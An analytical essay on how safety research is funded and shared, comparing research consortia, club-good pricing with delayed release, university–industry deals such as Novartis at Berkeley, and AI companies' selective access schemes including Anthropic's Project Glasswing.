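SEMATECH charged its members 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The fee was therefore 2% of sales for a company that sold $50 million of chips, but 0.3% for one that sold $5 billion. Many small companies said they couldn't afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year. SEMATECH also refused to admit foreign-owned companies in its early years, even those with factories in the United States.

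Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan that found some evidence that SEMATECH's technical announcements helped non-members as well. In 1991, the consortium also dropped a rule that had originally made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any machines they had developed with its help.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can build or widely deploy the most advanced models, have a record of working on safety, and intend to contribute. These rules are reasonable for a group that exchanges secrets, but they exclude careless developers, who most need other companies' safety methods. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not on its 2025 member list, so criminals may be able to avoid the members' shared defences by using those companies' models. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting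 with other developers of advanced AI.

University researchers and the public also have no vote on what the Forum studies. Its briefs deal mainly with dangers from outsiders, such as terrorists, hackers and people who copy a company's model by training another on its answers. Members can study these dangers without criticising each other. None of the titles up to July 2026 mentions flattery, emotional dependence on chatbots or companies that release models too early. This is weak evidence that the Forum deliberately avoids these subjects, because its stated purpose is to deal with severe risks to public safety. It has also published on outside assessments of companies and on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, both of which could produce unwelcome findings.

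Members can influence a consortium by threatening to leave as well as by voting. SEMATECH lost three members in 1992 and 1993, after it shifted money from its own research to grants for equipment makers. All three had complained about the change. An AI consortium that published a damaging comparison of its members' models might lose the company that came last, along with its money.

The members could reduce that risk by committing their money for several years and agreeing on the tests and a publication date before anyone knows the results. An outside body could then run the tests and publish every member's score, including the scores of any company that had left.

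## Exclusive access for those who pay

Companies are more willing to pay for research if those that refuse can't see the results. In the five-company example, an open study fails because each company could gain 30 from it while paying nothing. Suppose the organiser instead turns the study from a public good into a club good by showing the results only to companies that have paid 20. Each company now gains 10 overall by paying and nothing by refusing, so all five pay and the study goes ahead.

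The five companies gain 50 between them after paying for the study. If the results had been open, the total gain would have been 250, because the study was also worth 200 to people outside the companies. A little of that 200 may still reach the public through safer products, but other researchers can't build on the findings and other developers can't use them.

### Selling a head start

The companies could recover part of the loss by publishing the results later. Each company would then be paying to see them early, so the delay has to be long enough to make early access worth the fee. If the benefit still to come from the results halves every *h* months, a head start of *D* months is worth

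$$30\,(1-2^{-D/h})$$

to each company. This has to be at least 20. Suppose also that everyone else would receive their 200 evenly over five years, so each month of delay costs them about 3.3.

| Time for a company's remaining benefit to halve | Shortest delay that makes a fee of 20 worthwhile | What everyone else still gains |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 168 |
| 1 year | 19 months | 137 |
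| 2 years | 38 months | 73 |
| Any, if the results stay private | No release | 0 |

Delayed release therefore works best in a fast-moving field, where companies care most about the first few months. A lower fee also allows a shorter delay. If a government paid half the cost of the study, each company would pay 10, and the 9.5-month delay in the first row would fall to 3.5 months.

But the public may also need the results quickly. A way to protect this year's AI models could be nearly worthless by the time the companies release it. Companies may also ask for a longer delay than they need, because the delay holds back competitors who didn't pay.

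A company may pay a university for the first chance to license its discoveries, or join a laboratory whose members share what it produces. AI companies can also let outsiders they choose use a model or data that others can't get, sometimes for free.

### Novartis at Berkeley

In 1998, the plant and microbial biology department at the University of California, Berkeley, made a deal with the Swiss company Novartis. The department needed both money and data. A few large companies held so much of the important information about plant genes that the department doubted it could still train graduate students properly, according to *Diluting Public Patrimony or Inventive Response to Increasing Knowledge Asymmetries* (La Porte, 1999). AI researchers at universities are in a similar position, because companies own the most capable models.

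Novartis agreed to pay the Berkeley department $25 million over five years and to give it access to the company's confidential genetic database. A third of the money went on overheads, leaving about $3.3 million a year for research. A committee of three Berkeley scientists and two Novartis representatives divided this among researchers. Of the department's 33 academics, 30 took part. La Porte chaired the faculty committee that questioned the deal, but accepted that it gave researchers more freedom than almost any ordinary grant.

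In return, Novartis got the first right to negotiate for about 30% of the discoveries. Berkeley kept the patents and any royalties, as the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight* reported at the time. Novartis had 90 days to negotiate exclusively for each discovery it chose, and the researchers had to wait that long to publish, according to Times Higher Education's *$25 million way to go*.

The company got very little for its money. *Syngenta ends plant-research deal with Berkeley* (Dalton, 2003) reports that Syngenta, which took over the contract when Novartis separated its agricultural business, looked at about 375 research abstracts and then let the deal lapse. Ten researchers from Michigan State University spent more than two years reviewing the agreement for Berkeley's faculty. Blumenstyk (2004) reports that Berkeley sought patents on 20 of the department's inventions during the agreement, half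 of which the company's money had at least partly funded. The company showed interest in six and licensed none.

The reviewers' strongest criticism was that the company's first rights also covered federally funded work. The company supplied only 27% of the department's outside research money. It could take at most a third of the discoveries, but this cap didn't help much because the company could see them all and choose the best.

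Lawrence Busch, who led the review, said that "none of the worst fears came to pass" but that the greatest hopes hadn't either. The department's research funding rose during the deal, but so did funding at two similar departments without such a deal. The company could read work by students and junior researchers before publication. Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights* reports that nobody had asked the students beforehand, though many of them said it never caused a delay. A Berkeley official told Dalton that the money had paid for "a lot of blue-sky research that would not otherwise have taken place". The official had reason to defend the deal, but his claim is plausible because the researchers chose their own topics.

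The clearest harm was to Ignacio Chapela, a biologist who had spoken out against the agreement. Berkeley denied him tenure, a permanent post. The reviewers took no position on whether he deserved it, but had little doubt that the deal had affected the decision. Berkeley later reversed the decision, according to *Biotech deal still clouds tenure* (2005) from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food. There is no sign that the company asked Berkeley to deny him tenure, but university managers who depend on a sponsor may protect it without being asked.

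### What changes when companies pay

One department's experience doesn't show what usually happens. In a 2014 article in *Nature*, the economist Brian Wright and colleagues examined more than 12,000 inventions from University of California campuses and laboratories. Companies licensed the industry-funded inventions more often than the federally funded ones, and later patents cited them more often. So company money doesn't simply keep university inventions out of use. But companies presumably fund the projects most likely to be useful to them, which would produce the same pattern even if their money made no difference.

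*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) got round this problem by looking at researchers who lost federal money for reasons unrelated to their own work. It used grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, covering about 18,000 people, to find narrow fields in which federal funding had suddenly dropped by at least 40%. It then compared researchers in those fields with researchers in fields without such a cut.

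| Outcome for researchers in the affected fields | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that get any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being named on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down by about 80% of the average |

The papers that disappeared were mostly basic research and highly cited work. The extra patents were cited less than usual and more often belonged to private companies. When a private company owned a patent from university research, that company had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

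Some of the fall in publications must be due to researchers having less money, but that can't easily explain why they patented more. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies' contracts usually claim broad rights to the results, while federal grants leave researchers free to publish them or start a business.

The publication figures come from a database of medicine and the life sciences, where patents matter more than they do in AI. An AI company might instead ask for early access to code or a say over publication, neither of which would appear in patent records. Still, the results give reason to doubt that company money can replace public money without changing the research. The American government made that assumption in 2004, when it cut one defence agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million and gave rising corporate funding as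 one of its reasons.

### Membership laboratories and the price of entry

La Porte describes a more common arrangement than Berkeley's, in which 6 or 12 companies each contribute some money and work with a few researchers. The MIT Media Lab has worked in a similar way, giving member companies royalty-free use of inventions made there during their membership. Members of such a laboratory share a club good, whereas a single sponsor with an exclusive licence has something close to a private good.

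Admitting more companies lowers each member's fee. If a sixth company joined the five in the example, the fee would fall from 20 to 16.7. But a member would rather keep out a competitor that would use the results to take more than 3.3 of the member's profit. Membership laboratories should therefore grow more easily when their members are in different industries, but the leading AI companies are in the same one.

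A fee or a complicated licence also discourages researchers who only want to try something. The best evidence comes from laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted mice made with these methods had to get costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. After that, academics needed only a one-page form and a small fee, as the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains.

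The agreements didn't affect mice made by other methods, so economists could use those for comparison. An early version of their study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), covered 2,171 kinds of mice, 130 of which had become easier to get. Each kind had a paper announcing it, and scientists who use that kind normally cite the paper.

Citations to papers on the newly available mice rose by 30% compared with the others. Most of the increase came from scientists who hadn't cited that mouse before, whose citations rose by 38%. Citations from earlier users rose by 13%, which could have been chance. The effect grew over time, from 22% in the first three years after a short adjustment period to 43% later. The newcomers took the research in new directions, which the economists measured by counting subject keywords that had never appeared with a particular mouse.

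The published version, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the number of new mice scientists created once they had to share them so cheaply. But DuPont's methods already existed when the agreements opened them up, so the study can't show whether a company would have paid to develop or buy the methods if it had expected to give them away. It is much better evidence about what research loses when a tool is restricted than about what it takes to get one made.

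### Researcher access to AI models

Paying customers of an AI company get only part of what outside researchers want. They can send questions to a model and read its answers, but they usually can't see its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the data it learned from. They also can't see how other people use the model.

Companies' schemes for researchers often lower the price without giving much more access. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic gave free credits for work on safety and alignment. This helps a student who couldn't afford an experiment. But if the mouse results apply here, who gets access matters as much as the price, and an application process that favours established safety researchers may exclude the people most likely to ask something new.

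Closer partnerships can give researchers more access, but with more conditions. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication. Requiring approval may be a reasonable way to check that a paper reveals no private conversations, but it is hard to justify if the company can also block papers it dislikes, because readers then can't tell whether the published findings are typical.

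The same paper calls for companies to give outside researchers standard, controlled access to records of how people use their models. It acknowledges that companies could be sued over what the records contain, and suggests giving them legal protection in return for access. This protection would address one of their better reasons for refusing.

### Early access to Claude Mythos

The largest case of selective access so far is in computer security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company worried the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic decided to give the model to defenders before anyone else.

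Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million per organisation. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

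The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic says the maintainers have since fixed both. For many flaws that were not yet fixed, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document describing the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that it had them when it published the hash.

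*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, and required each to meet its security standards first. In October it moved to three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

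Only members of Project Glasswing can use the model, but much of what they produce with it is a public good. If the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux is safer, including Anthropic's competitors. This makes the project quite different from a study whose results stay with the companies that paid for it. When a bank uses the model to repair its own systems, fewer people benefit, though its customers still do.

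Finding flaws makes software safer only after somebody has written a fix and users have installed it, so the number found is a poor measure of success. The June update gives no total for flaws fixed, and says that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If maintainers could repair 1,000 flaws a month, fixing all 10,000 would take ten months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. At that rate of repair, maintainers would finish in time only if those models took at least ten months to arrive. After six months, 4,000 flaws would still be open.

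Giving mostly credits rather than cash may have added to the bottleneck. Credits pay for finding flaws, but the volunteers who maintain free software need time and money to repair them. Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups and promised 25 times as much in credits. It has since said that members also use the model to write fixes, and that it wants to shift its support towards repairs.

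Anthropic also benefits, because the programme introduces its most expensive model to large customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all partners, sell access to the model through their cloud services. The choice of partners is still defensible, since these companies run much of the world's software. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, and it had admitted only about 200 organisations by June.

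### Safety research that stays inside companies

Companies do much of the restricted safety research on their own, without members, and tell nobody about it. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of this and draws on conversations with current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its research on extreme risks. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing mostly practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm. Two Anthropic researchers said staff are generally free to publish but weigh the benefit against the effort.

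That effort may be the main reason so much stays private. Writing a paper takes weeks, and a small improvement to a filter may not seem worth the time. But the post also suggests less innocent motives. A company might hide a safety method that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it. It might also keep a method secret until a new law requires something similar, so that rivals would struggle to comply. The post gives no documented case of either.

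Companies are probably most tempted to keep a method secret when it makes their product better. As one commenter on the post points out, customers have little reason to choose a supplier because it lowers the risk of human extinction, so a company loses few sales by publishing research on extreme risks unless the same method also makes its model more useful.

### The case against restricting safety findings

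The main problem with selling access to safety research is that the companies least willing to pay are likely to be the careless ones. In the earlier example, where five companies each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, suppose three of them buy a method that removes their own risk and keep it to themselves. The combined yearly risk falls from about 4.9% to 2.0% and stays there until the other two can use the method. Withholding an ordinary discovery for a year deprives outsiders of some profit or convenience, but withholding this one leaves everybody, including the three buyers, exposed to the 2.0% risk for another year.

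Closed research also leads to repeated work. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites interviews with people at self-driving car companies, who saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee remarked on how many driverless cars around San Francisco were collecting the same data over and over. In AI, outsiders who can't see companies' work may repeat it, or avoid an obvious question because they wrongly assume a company has already answered it.

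A company that grants access can also take it away. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. Facebook said they had broken its data collection rules, and the researchers said it was trying to silence them. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way, such disputes may make other researchers more cautious. Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic has reported a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

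### When restriction is worth the cost

Some findings, such as a working attack on a hospital's software, would help criminals if everyone had them, so it makes sense at first to tell only the people who can repair the flaw. This reason for secrecy usually ends at some point, for example once most users have installed the repair. It is also a better reason to withhold the details of an attack than to hide that a weakness exists. Anthropic's hashes let it record that a weakness exists without revealing the details.

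The argument that restricted research is better than none is also sound, but only if nobody would pay for open research. In the five-company example, a private study adds 50 if the alternative is no study. If a foundation or government would have funded the same study openly, private funding loses 200. Companies have an obvious reason to say they will pay only for exclusive results, so a university could ask for bids with different publication delays before it agrees to any restriction. Berkeley invited competing bids and rejected the four from American companies as predatory.

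When a university or research group accepts some restriction, the terms matter a good deal. The institution can set the publication date before anyone knows the results and exclude work that others have paid for from the sponsor's rights. A company could promise researchers access to its models for a fixed period and let an outside body decide whether a researcher has broken the rules. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that auditors bound by confidentiality examine companies' unpublished safety work. They could check whether a company is withholding a finding because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, which nobody outside the company can do now.
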